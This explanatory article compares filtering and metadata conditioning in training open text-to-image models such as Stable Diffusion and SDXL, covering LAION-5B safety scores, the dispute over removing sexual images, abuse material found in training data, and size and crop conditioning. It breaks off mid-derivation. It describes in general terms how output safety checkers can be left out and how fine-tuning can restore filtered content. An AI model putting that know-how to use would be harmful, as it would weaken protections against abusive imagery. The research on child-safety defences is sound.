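# Filtering versus metadata conditioning in the training of open image generators

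## How open image generators learn from scored web images

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large number of captioned pictures from the public web. Some of these pictures are tiny, some carry a seller's watermark, and some are pornographic. Developers who don't want the generator to produce similar pictures have two main ways to handle them. In filtering, they discard the unwanted pictures before training. In metadata conditioning, they keep them and give the network a fact or score about each one, such as its original size or the estimated probability that it is sexual. Users can then set that value when they generate a picture.

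The choice between filtering and metadata conditioning is easiest to study in open generators, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) and often describe the training images. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion is the main example because its successive versions treated unwanted images differently.

### Latent diffusion

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Early models did this directly on the pixels, and training the strongest of them often took hundreds of GPU days. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran this process on a compressed version of the picture instead, and Stable Diffusion follows their design.

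Training has two stages. The developer begins with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images. The encoder turns a picture $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers $z$, the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into a picture that looks almost the same. In SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes a latent of 128 by 128. The developer then freezes the autoencoder and trains a second, larger network to remove noise from latents. Each training step goes as follows:

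1. The training program picks an image and its caption $y$, and encodes the image as $z$.
2. It draws a noise level $k$ at random and adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent, more of it at higher levels, which gives $z_k$.
3. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the noise level and an encoded caption $\tau(y)$, and estimates the noise.
4. The program adjusts the weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error of that estimate.

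Over the whole dataset this amounts to minimising

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_k, k, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right].$$

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and this repeats, typically for some tens of steps. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass. The formula averages over the training images, so an image the developer discarded does not affect the weights.

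The symbol $\tau$ is the text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into numbers that guide the image network. Stable Diffusion uses ready-made text encoders from the CLIP family. OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn pictures and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers called embeddings) in one shared space, where a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L, that 2.0 and 2.1 use OpenCLIP ViT-H, which comes from an open-source project for training CLIP-like models, and that SDXL uses two encoders side by side. Changing the encoder can alter what a prompt produces even if the training images stay the same.

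### Guidance and the measurement of quality

A network trained in this way follows prompts only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed as a replacement for an older method that needed a separate image classifier. During training, the program blanks out the caption for a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program combines them:

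$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_k, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_k, \varnothing).$$

With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. A larger $w$ moves each step further towards the prompt and away from what the network would draw without one. Many authors write the same rule with a guidance scale $g = 1 + w$. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) also uses this form, which adds $g$ times the difference between the prompt estimate and the empty-prompt estimate to the empty-prompt estimate. At $g = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and above 1 the result goes past the ordinary estimate. Stronger guidance gives pictures that match the prompt better but resemble one another more, a trade-off that the recent textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also describes.

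A negative prompt, which describes what the user does not want, can replace the empty prompt. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives the formula in this form, with one estimate for the positive prompt, one for the negative prompt, and a step away from the negative estimate. The formula does not require text inputs, so if a network has learned to take a quality score as an input, the program can also push towards a high score and away from a low one.

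Researchers often summarise the quality of a generator with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. They run real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and record the activations of one of its inner layers. They then compute the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of these activations for the generated images, and the same quantities $m_r$ and $C_r$ for the real ones, and measure the distance between the two bell curves that these numbers define:

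$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_r - 2\,(C C_r)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. FID is computed on whole collections of images, so it penalises a generator that makes good pictures with too little variety. It can also differ from human preferences. In a user study by Podell and colleagues, participants chose among SDXL with and without an extra refinement stage, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They preferred one or other of the two SDXL variants about 85 per cent of the time, but the FID scores did not reflect this improvement. Podell and colleagues still consider the measure reasonable on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, because Inception was trained on ImageNet.

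### LAION-5B and its scores

The early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Beaumont (2022) announced it in *LAION-5B* on 31 March 2022 on behalf of LAION, a non-profit research organisation. In the paper of the same name, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain how they built it. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the text a page supplies in case an image cannot be displayed. They used CLIP to measure how well each text fitted its image, and dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This step removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion images. LAION-5B is therefore already filtered, though for matching captions and not for decency or beauty.

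LAION distributes links to images, so anyone who wants to train on the collection has to download the images from their original addresses. Each link comes with the caption, the image's height and width, the CLIP similarity, and two scores between 0 and 1 from automatic detectors, one for watermarks and one for NSFW ("not safe for work") content, which here means sexual or nude images. The NSFW detector flagged 3 per cent of the images, or roughly 175 million. LAION tried to filter out illegal material but deliberately kept and tagged other potentially offensive images, so that researchers could study curation and users could decide for themselves. Schuhmann and colleagues advised against trusting the tags to produce a truly safe subset, and against using the dataset for anything but academic research.

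The NSFW score is usually called *punsafe*, the probability that an image is unsafe. CLIP's image encoder (the ViT-L/14 version) turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. A second, very small network takes only this embedding as input and returns a value between 0 and 1. This works because CLIP places pictures with similar content near one another, so the small network only has to learn which regions of the embedding space hold sexual images. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, a component of its data-curation software that uses the same LAION classifier, needs a download of only about 20 megabytes.

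The LAION team gathered over 682,000 images to train its detectors, mostly by searching an earlier LAION dataset for pictures whose embeddings were close to those of certain keywords. Of the five groups of images, the team counted "neutral" and "drawing" as safe, and "porn", "hentai" and "sexy" as unsafe, so the unsafe category appears to include suggestive pictures as well as pornographic ones. According to the notes Schuhmann (2022) published with the classifier's code, people checked the labels of the test set but not all of those in the training set.

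Every classifier of this kind marks some harmless images as unsafe. Schuhmann and colleagues report that an earlier detector, which worked on the images directly, caught 96.45 per cent of the unsafe test images and wrongly rejected 7.96 per cent of the safe ones. Those figures do not apply to the punsafe scores, because a detector that rejected safe web images at that rate would have flagged about 8 per cent of the collection or more, and the released detector flagged 3 per cent. A punsafe score of 0.1 also does not necessarily mean that one in ten images with that score is sexual, since the score is a network's output and may not be calibrated as a probability. By default, NVIDIA discards images that score above 0.5, but it advises users to look at a sample of scores before choosing a threshold.

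A third score estimates attractiveness. LAION trained small models to predict how much people would say they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The first was a linear model, again on CLIP embeddings, trained on only 5,000 rated images, all AI-generated. LAION then published subsets above fixed cut-offs, with 120 million images scoring over 7 and 8 million over 8.

Stable Diffusion's developers filtered its training data from the beginning. Schuhmann and colleagues report that the model trained for 237,000 steps on the English part of LAION-5B, then 194,000 steps on a high-resolution subset and 905,000 steps on a subset with high aesthetic scores. In the last 390,000 steps, the developers dropped the caption 10 per cent of the time, as classifier-free guidance requires.

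### Filtering and conditioning defined

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its caption and $s$ a score attached to it, such as punsafe. A developer who filters chooses a threshold $t$, trains only on images with $s < t$, and so obtains a model of

$$p(x \mid y,\; s < t),$$

the distribution of images that go with a caption *and* fall below the threshold. (For an aesthetic score the inequality points the other way.) A developer who conditions trains on every image, passes $s$ to the network as a further input beside the caption, and obtains a model of

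$$p(x \mid y,\, s),$$

with $s$ left open until someone generates a picture. The caption is already a form of conditioning, and the score adds another. LAION had both uses in mind for its tags, which it offered for "custom filtering (or conditioning!)".

The two distributions have a simple relation:

$$p(x \mid y,\, s<t) = \frac{\int_{s<t} p(x \mid y, s)\,p(s \mid y)\,ds}{P(s<t \mid y)}.$$

The filtered distribution is a weighted mixture of the conditional ones, so a perfect conditional model could reproduce it by drawing values of $s$ below $t$ in the right proportions and generating from each. With the limited data and capacity of real networks, filtering and conditioning give different results because different images have shaped the weights.

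Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 images have the caption "a woman on a beach" and 300 of them score above the threshold. Under filtering, the network trains on the other 700, so beaches become rarer relative to subjects the filter almost never removes, such as bowls of soup. The filter also removes any false positives among the 300. Under conditioning, the network trains on all 1,000, and the 300 help set the same weights it uses when a user asks for a low score. The user can also ask for a high score, whereas filtering fixes that choice before training.

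How strict a filter is depends on its threshold. A punsafe cut-off of 0.1 removes far more images than one of 0.98, which removes only images that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe.

### Why open weights matter

A company that runs its image generator on its own servers can inspect every prompt and finished picture, but it loses that control once it publishes the model's weights. Stable Diffusion comes with a separate program that checks each finished image and blocks it if it looks sexual. Anyone who runs the model at home can leave this checker out. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) concluded that carefully selecting the training images is probably much more effective than any output filter, though they offered this as a design principle and did not test it.

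Open weights also allow fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training, and it can counteract the developer's choices about data. OpenAI had published a version of its generator GLIDE after removing people and hate symbols from the training images, and this version could not draw humans. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to restore this ability by fine-tuning the model on LAION-5B. They began on a single consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, then moved to eight data-centre GPUs and about 25 million image-text pairs, from which they dropped those tagged as NSFW. They present the results as sample pictures beside GLIDE's, including one of a group of people standing in a street.

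Open models are also useful for research. Podell and colleagues argue that closed models make it hard to reproduce results or assess a model's biases impartially. Outsiders can run the published versions of Stable Diffusion on the same prompts and compare the outputs.

### The Stable Diffusion releases

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022, initially for researchers, and released it to the public on 22 August. Version 2.0 followed in November 2022, with a new text encoder and training images filtered with a strict punsafe cut-off. Version 2.1, released in December 2022, used a looser cut-off and the same encoder. The image network hardly grew, from 860 million parameters in versions 1.4 and 1.5 to 865 million in 2.0 and 2.1. SDXL, released in July 2023, had 2.6 billion parameters, and its developers fed the original size and crop position of each training image to the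 network.

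## The case for removing images before training

Stability AI kept sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and many users protested as soon as the model appeared in November 2022. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, defended the decision on Discord with two arguments. He said that an open model that can draw both children and sexual content can combine them, and that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. OpenAI had used the second argument earlier in 2022 to explain why it filtered the training data of DALL·E 2.

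The dispute is about legal pictures of adults, some pornographic and others only nude or suggestive. Nobody in it defends keeping child sexual abuse material, which is illegal. Mostaque said he wanted to prevent child abuse, not to censor sexual images.

### Children and sexual content in one model

Mostaque told users that Stability AI had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" because generators combine what they have learned. A model that has seen many penguins and many libraries can draw a penguin in a library, even if no training picture showed one. Similarly, a model trained on harmless photographs of children and legal pornography may be able to produce abuse material, even if its developer removed every illegal image. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) start from the US legal definition,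 which has two components, sexually explicit conduct and a person under 18. They argue that a developer has to filter out at least one of these to keep a model from combining them.

People were already misusing open models to make child sexual abuse material. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety non-profit Thorn, describes how the open-source community's advances in generating realistic adult images also helped people make abuse material. When Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out, The Verge (2022) reported the same risk, as well as the risk of people making sexual images of real people without their consent. These risks are harder to manage in an open model because its developer cannot check what people generate on their own computers.

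The combination argument does not settle which component the developer should remove. In *NSFW Filtering*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, an anonymous user called R2P2 quoted Mostaque and drew the opposite conclusion, that the developer should remove the children and keep the adult art. R2P2 added that violent video games had managed for over a decade without child characters whom players can kill. To choose, a developer has to judge which loss damages the model less. Creţu and colleagues measured some of the damage from removing children. Their filtered models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and less often drew young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or a "mother". OpenAI's version of GLIDE trained without images of people could not draw humans at all. By keeping the children, Stability AI also kept the family photographs and school scenes that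 ordinary users probably ask for more often than nudity.

Many of the users who objected cared about artistic freedom. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community project for sexual images that was planning to raise money for unrestricted models, told The Decoder that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Artnet News quoted a user who felt that removing parts of the dataset went against Stability AI's original values. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, also noted the accusations of censorship. Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune the model on sexual images, and that no critic had given him a comprehensible reason for publishing a model with both children and sexual content. His critics had shown that the filter restricted adult users, but not that a model with both kinds of image would be safe.

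A more serious objection is that filtering does not prevent the combination. Creţu and colleagues measure protection by the effort that misuse takes. Let $r$ be the chance that a single attempt produces the unwanted picture. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-r)^n,$$

and they take the smallest $n$ that raises this chance to a chosen level as the difficulty of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter halves $r$ from 20 to 10 per cent. The attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of success rise from 14 to 29. Since a generator makes a picture in seconds, that is a small obstacle. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further before trying. To protect an open model, Creţu and colleagues therefore say, a developer should aim to make such adaptation about as laborious as training from scratch.

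Creţu and colleagues tested the removal of child images by training image models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. For ethical and legal reasons they used a harmless stand-in for abuse material, a picture of a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether the models had produced one. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children. The best found 94 per cent of them, which in a collection of billions would leave millions of child images in place. A model trained on the filtered data needed only a few more attempts than the unfiltered one to produce the stand-in, though the children in its images looked at least six years older. Further training on a modest number of child images removed most of the remaining difficulty, and they showed that this works even after perfect filtering. They conclude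 that current child filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

The result probably applies to Stability AI's filter too, although the experiment removed images of children rather than sexual images, and both its datasets were much smaller than LAION-5B. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter children partly because "child" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct", which they consider hard to filter effectively. A developer who removes sexual images should therefore expect to miss some too, and further training can teach the model what the filter kept out.

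### Adding is easier than forgetting

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images, after removing pictures of graphic violence and sexual content. In a 2022 post on the model's pre-training mitigations, OpenAI explained that without this filter the model would learn to produce such pictures on request and might also return them by accident in response to innocent prompts. Filtering can therefore protect users who never wanted an explicit picture, even if it does little to stop someone determined to misuse the model.

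OpenAI built its filter in four steps:

1. Staff wrote a specification of each category of image to remove.
2. They collected a few hundred examples that belonged in the category and a few hundred that did not.
3. They improved the classifier by active learning, in which the program selects the images that people should label next.
4. They ran the finished classifier over the whole dataset.

The third step had two parts, one for each kind of classifier error. To reduce false positives, OpenAI set the classifier to flag nearly every bad image, and people then labelled the flagged images, most of which were harmless. To find the bad images that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data and noted which bad images they tended to classify as safe. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label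 those too.

For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall (the share of bad images that the filter catches) over precision (the share of caught images that are actually bad). Raising one usually lowers the other. The filter discarded roughly 5 per cent of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, which comes to ten million or more. Most of the discarded images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

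OpenAI accepted this loss because it could fine-tune the model on more data later if the filter discarded harmless images, whereas "it's much harder to make the model forget something that it has already learned". This argument supports a strict threshold even when a classifier makes many false positives, as long as the developer can repair the loss afterwards. The filter also removed a larger share of the images of women than of those of men, so OpenAI had to reweight the remaining images to compensate.

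Mostaque applied the same reasoning to an open model. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base. Stability AI would supply a plain model, and users who wanted sexual images, celebrities or particular artists could fine-tune it to produce them.

The argument for filtering is stronger for DALL·E 2 than for Stable Diffusion. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2's weights, so it could decide what to add back and for whom. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, so anyone, including the people the filter is meant to stop, can add anything by fine-tuning the model, as an experiment by Creţu and colleagues showed. Language models may behave differently, since EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that models trained on filtered data resisted later tampering.

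Part of the argument still holds for open models, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Stability AI loosened its filter in version 2.1 within weeks of releasing 2.0, but it could not tighten the filter on earlier versions. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported in August 2024 that an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford researchers had called the most popular model for explicit imagery, had stayed easily accessible until that week. Runway, Stability AI's partner, then removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but this did not affect the copies people already had. A developer who has removed too much can publish a looser model the next month, so it is sensible to be cautious in the first release of an open model.

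Filtering is expensive to revise, though. If the developer finds out after training that the filter should have covered another subject, removing that subject properly means filtering billions of images again and training a new model. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove chosen concepts from finished models to avoid retraining them. If their methods became reliable, OpenAI would have much less reason to discard so many harmless images.

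### Abuse material in LAION-5B

Until late 2023, according to PBS, researchers who work against child abuse thought that some AI tools could produce abusive images only by combining adult pornography with harmless pictures of children. Then *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory report, showed that LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's early training images, contained abuse material.

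Thiel mainly used hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file to identify it, like fingerprints. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can look for matches without viewing the pictures. Exact hashes match only identical files, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA also recognises slightly altered copies. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to the ones he had found. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the images came from a wide range of places, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

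LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023. After working for eight months with the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It compared its stored hashes with more than 16 million from these organisations and with Thiel's list, so its staff did not have to open the suspected links. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's validators had confirmed. It also removed links to pictures that might contain children's private information, at the request of Human Rights Watch.

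LAION and Thiel disagree about how much abuse material the dataset held. LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound and thinks many of them were already dead. According to IT World Canada's *Scraped images of sexually abused children found in AI training database*, the Stanford researchers called their own count a "significant undercount", partly because the lists of known hashes are incomplete. LAION's bound covers only material that the partner organisations knew about in July 2024, so it does not limit the number of images that nobody had yet identified.

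Conditioning cannot replace filtering for abuse images, because a developer has to keep an image to train on it with a label, and no label makes an abuse image lawful to keep. The punsafe score can help find these images. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99 and none scored below 0.95, although its log of the work also includes 92 items from Thiel that scored below 0.95. A filter on sexual content would therefore have removed nearly all the known abuse images, and probably many unknown ones that hash lists cannot catch.

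This supports filtering, but it does not support a very strict threshold. Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions, and LAION set their cut-offs for different purposes:

| Version | Further images removed after the hash matching | Share of LAION-5B removed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | punsafe above 0.95, if keywords in the text also look suspicious | 1.1 per cent (about 65 million) |
| Research-safe | also those with punsafe above 0.45, to remove most sexual images | 3.0 per cent in all (about 176 million) |

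LAION chose the 0.95 cut-off with abuse material in mind. For every link that matched a hash list, this version leaves out about 29,000 other images as a precaution, and still keeps almost 99 per cent of the collection. Stable Diffusion 2's developers used a cut-off of 0.1, which they describe as conservative in the model card that Microsoft hosts. Most of the images that score between the two cut-offs are legal, so the case for removing them has to rest on the combination argument or on sparing users unwanted pictures. LAION warns that current filters alone are not reliable enough to keep abuse material out of web-scale data, and advises developers to obtain hash lists from child-protection organisations.

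Thiel wanted developers to do more than clean the data. The Stanford report recommended that developers withdraw models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). When LAION published the cleaned version, Thiel praised the improvement and again called for the withdrawal of "tainted models".

### What developers have promised

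In April 2024 ten companies agreed to child-safety principles that Thorn had drawn up with All Tech Is Human, a responsible-technology organisation. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Thorn, 2024), and Invoke joined in July. They promised to detect and remove abuse material from their training data, report confirmed cases to the authorities, test whether their models could produce such material, and publish their progress. 404 Media's *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something* said at the time that the collaboration so far amounted to a white paper. Thorn (2025) collected the first progress reports that March.

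The principles include Mostaque's combination argument, and the companies promise to "address the risk" of training on data that contains both depictions of children and adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues cite a firmer recommendation from Thorn and All Tech Is Human, to filter children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and report that many companies have pledged to follow it. The published promise is weaker because a company could address the risk in another way, such as blocking prompts. Thorn's later guidance for companies lists separating child-related content from adult sexual material as its own measure, for images, video and audio.

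In December 2025, Creţu and colleagues wrote that developers very commonly drop images that are too small or have poor captions, but less commonly drop images for what they show. The most prominent examples they give of filtering by subject are LAION's removal of illegal content and Stability AI's use of NSFW scores to filter the data for Stable Diffusion 2. They add that other researchers still obtained explicit pictures from the Stable Diffusion 2 models. LAION now applies the 0.45 cut-off to every dataset it derives from Re-LAION-5B, so developers who build on those datasets start from filtered images.

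### The European ban on intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It has also banned those that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording. Nobody may place such systems on the market, put them into service or use them. Fines run up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

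A general-purpose generator can fall under the ban even if its developer never intended it to make such pictures. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, on the political deal that preceded the law, the ban covers both systems made for that purpose and systems that a provider sells without reasonable safety measures against it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards but does not list filtering the training data.

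Whether the ban covers people who release weights depends largely on what counts as an AI system. The amended AI Act applies to providers inside and outside the EU, and it lists providers of AI systems separately from providers of general-purpose AI models (Osborne Clarke, 2026). The ban refers only to AI systems. A company that turns open weights into an app for European customers clearly provides a system, but the wording is less clear about a developer who publishes only the weights. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

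If the ban does cover bare weights, Kitson's two examples would do little to help the publishers of those weights, because home users can leave such checks out. The choice of training data shapes the weights themselves, so developers of open models may want to cite filtering as their safety measure. A regulator could answer, citing Creţu and colleagues, that a short round of fine-tuning undoes the filtering. In any case, the ban does not cover sexual pictures of invented adults, or of real adults who have given explicit consent, so it does not in itself require developers to remove legal adult images from the training data.

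## The case for keeping images: size and crop conditioning in SDXL

Small images don't pose the dangers that led Stability AI to discard sexual ones, so they show more simply what a developer loses by discarding images. All the images in a training batch must have the same height and width, and a photograph of 200 by 300 pixels is too small to fill a training square of 256 by 256. Developers usually either discarded such photographs or enlarged them. Podell and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 as examples of models whose developers discarded images with a side shorter than 512 pixels.

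Neither discarding small images nor enlarging them suited SDXL. Even a minimum of 256 pixels a side, half the older one, would have excluded 39 per cent of its pre-training dataset. Enlarging keeps those images, but the computer has to fill in pixels between the real ones, which softens edges. A generator trained on many such images sometimes produces blurry pictures too.

Podell and colleagues kept the small images, enlarged them, and gave the network each image's original height and width as an extra input. They treated cropping similarly and called both techniques micro-conditioning. The labels are very easy to obtain, because the training program reads them from the file or from its own cropping step. A punsafe or aesthetic score, by contrast, comes from a classifier that someone has to train and that makes mistakes.

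### How the network receives an image's size

A network makes poor use of a single raw number such as 200. It already has a way to take in one number, though, because at every training step it receives the noise level. SDXL encodes the size labels in the same way:

1. Before any resizing, the program records the original height and width.
2. It turns each of these numbers, $v$, into 256 numbers by reading off sine and cosine waves of 128 different frequencies:

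$$\phi(v) = \big(\cos(\omega_i v),\ \sin(\omega_i v)\big)_{i=0,\dots,127}, \qquad \omega_i = 10000^{-i/128}.$$

3. It joins the results for height and width end to end.
4. A small network maps the joined vector to the length of the noise-level vector, and the program adds the two together.

These wave values are called Fourier features. The fastest waves change noticeably between 200 and 201 pixels, while the slowest barely change between 200 and 1,000, so together they give the network both fine and coarse information about the size. Every part of the network that uses the noise level now also receives the size, so the network can learn which features of a picture go with a small original.

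The user then chooses the size when generating a picture. Podell and colleagues kept the prompts and random starting noise the same and changed only the requested size, and the pictures became visibly cleaner and more detailed as the size went up. The evidence is a set of sample pictures that readers judge by eye, from an intermediate version of SDXL trained at up to 512 pixels. The effect was harder to see after the last training stage, at about 1024 pixels, so size labels probably matter less in the model Stability AI released than in its earlier versions.

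### Crop position and target size

Cropping causes a different fault. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion often cut off part of the subject, such as the top of a cat's head. Podell and colleagues trace this to the usual way of preparing a batch, which is to resize each image so that its shorter side fits the training square, then crop a square at a random position along the longer side. This removes parts of many subjects, and the network learns to draw them that way.

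Their remedy is to record where the program made the cut. Take a photograph 200 pixels high and 300 wide, in the first training stage, where the target is 256 by 256:

1. The program records the original size, (200, 300).
2. It enlarges the photograph by a factor of 1.28, to 256 by 384.
3. The photograph is wider than it is high, so the program sets the top offset to 0 and draws a left offset at random between 0 and 128. Suppose it draws 40.
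4. It cuts out a square that starts 40 pixels from the left edge, which drops 40 columns on the left and 88 on the right, and it records the crop position as (0, 40).
5. The network trains on this square with the labels (200, 300) and (0, 40).

SDXL encodes the crop position with the same Fourier features as the image size and appends the result to the same vector. For a tall image, the training code draws the top offset at random and sets the left offset to zero.

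At generation, the user asks for a large original size, such as (1024, 1024), and a crop position of (0, 0). Podell and colleagues chose (0, 0) because the subject is usually near the middle in large image collections, so an uncropped picture tends to show all of it. The label (0, 0) is ambiguous on its own, because the program would also have recorded it for the example photograph if it had cut all 128 surplus columns from the right. A square original never needs cropping, however, so a square size together with (0, 0) describes an uncropped picture.

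Users can also ask for other crop positions and get pictures that look cut off. Random cropping gives the network more varied training pictures, and the crop label keeps most of the unwanted cropping out of the results. Developers could avoid most cropping by sorting images into groups, or buckets, of similar shape. Podell and colleagues accept that bucketing solves the same problem, but point out that their method keeps the extra variety and needs no data preparation.

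In the last training stage, Podell and colleagues used buckets anyway, because most screens aren't square. They defined 40 shapes, from 512 by 2048 pixels to 2048 by 512, each with about as many pixels as a 1024 by 1024 square and with sides in multiples of 64. Each batch came from a single bucket, and the bucket's height and width, the *target size*, became another label. Cropping now removed little, usually no more than 64 pixels, but they kept the crop label because removing it would have complicated the code.

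In the final version of SDXL, each image therefore comes with six numbers: original height and width, top and left offsets, and target height and width. Each number is encoded as 256 wave values, which together make a vector of 1,536 numbers. The code in the paper's appendix joins this vector to a summary of the prompt, then adds the result to the noise level. The labels and part of the prompt enter the network by the same route, which later caused some trouble.

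### The ImageNet test

Podell and colleagues tested size conditioning on ImageNet, which has class names such as "goldfish" instead of captions. They trained three latent diffusion models at 512 by 512 pixels. The first used only images with both sides of at least 512 pixels, which left 70,000 of roughly 1.3 million. The second used all the images without size labels, and the third used all the images with size labels. Each model then generated 5,000 pictures, and the third was always given the size label (512, 512).

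Besides FID, they reported the Inception Score, which does not compare generated pictures with real ones. It uses the probabilities $p(c \mid x)$ that the Inception network assigns to each class $c$ for a generated picture $x$:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)\Big).$$

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the class probabilities for one picture differ from the average over all the pictures. The score is high if Inception gives one class a high probability for each picture and the pictures cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, the score can't exceed 1,000.

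| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Only images of at least 512 pixels (70,000) | 43.84 | 110.64 |
| All images, no size label | 39.76 | 211.50 |
| All images, with size label | 36.53 | 215.34 |

The last row beats the first on both measures, and the middle row shows how much each of the two changes contributed. Keeping the small images lowered FID by 4.08 points, and labelling them lowered it by a further 3.23, or 44 per cent of the total gain. Keeping the images raised the Inception Score by 100.86 points, and labelling them added only 3.84, less than 4 per cent of the total.

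The measures probably disagree because they react differently to blur. Podell and colleagues attribute the first model's poor results to overfitting, meaning it learned its 70,000 images too closely and generalised badly. Overfitting worsens both measures. They attribute the unlabelled model's FID to a cluster of blurry pictures among its results. A blurry goldfish is still recognisable as a goldfish, so blur lowers the Inception Score only a little, but it worsens FID, which compares the pictures with real photographs.

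Keeping small images probably helped SDXL less than it helped the ImageNet models. The 512-pixel minimum removed about 95 per cent of ImageNet and left some 70 pictures per class. A 256-pixel minimum would have removed 39 per cent of SDXL's data, and training on the remaining 61 per cent of such a large collection is much less likely to cause overfitting. Labelling may also have helped SDXL less, because nearly all of the ImageNet pictures needed enlarging and most of SDXL's did not. A test of a milder filter, such as a 300-pixel minimum, would have been useful. Podell and colleagues did not publish a comparison of filtering and labelling for SDXL itself. Their user study compared whole models that also differed in size, text encoders and autoencoder, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

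### Why labelling should match filtering

The ImageNet result fits the general argument that a perfect conditional model could reproduce a filtered one, and the training loss shows how. Let $g$ be a label that is 1 for good images, here the large ones, and 0 for the rest, and let $\pi$ be the share of good images. The training loss of a model that receives $g$ splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \pi\,L_1(\theta) + (1-\pi)\,L_0(\theta),$$

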